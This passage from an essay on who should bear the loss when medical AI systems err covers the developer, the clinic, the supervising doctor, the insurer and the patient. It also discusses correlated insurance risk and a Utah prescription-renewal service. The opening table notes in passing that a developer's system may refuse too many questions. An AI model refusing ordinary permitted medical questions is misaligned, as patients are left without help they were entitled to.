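| Developer | Change the training, add limits, test with ordinary users, correct a fault for everyone at once | Never examines the patient, and may refuse too many questions |
| Clinic or business that deploys the system | Choose the system and its tasks, train staff, follow up patients | Cannot see inside the model or alter it |
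| Supervising professional | Examine the patient and overrule the system | Misses errors, especially if she sees the system's answer first |
| Insurer | Charge more for a bad record, insist on tests and reviews | Needs a record of claims, which a new system lacks |
| Client | Ask again, or consult someone else | Cannot judge the advice |

OpenAI's terms put the loss on the client, the party least able to prevent it. Ayres and Balkin also expect users to check what a model tells them before they publish it. That is a fair expectation of a journalist but not of a patient, who consulted the model because he could not judge for himself.

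When a patient uses a chatbot alone, the developer is usually the only other party who could have prevented the error. The case for sharing the loss is stronger in a clinic. Penda Health's warning lights achieved little until its managers appointed coaches, so a clinic that buys such a tool and ignores its alerts has caused part of the harm. Supervising doctors can miss errors too. The doctors in Pakistan often accepted planted errors even though they had been trained to expect mistakes. If the supervising doctor bore all the loss, a doctor with two minutes to approve each answer would be paying for errors she has no time to find.

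An insurer can set a premium from how often errors happen and what they cost, without knowing whether they were honest, and can lower it when a system improves. AI systems are hard to insure, however, because their errors are not independent. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a claim in a year. Their insurer can expect about 10 claims and will rarely see more than 20. If 1,000 clinics instead use one system with a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that harms a patient at every clinic, the average is also 10 claims a year, but the insurer faces no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies.

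In January 2026, Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah under an agreement with the state, announced that it had malpractice insurance covering the system. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, which would give the insurer some record of the system's performance. Renewals are comparatively easy to insure because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The insurer of a chatbot that explains dizzy spells would also have to cover errors in diagnosis.
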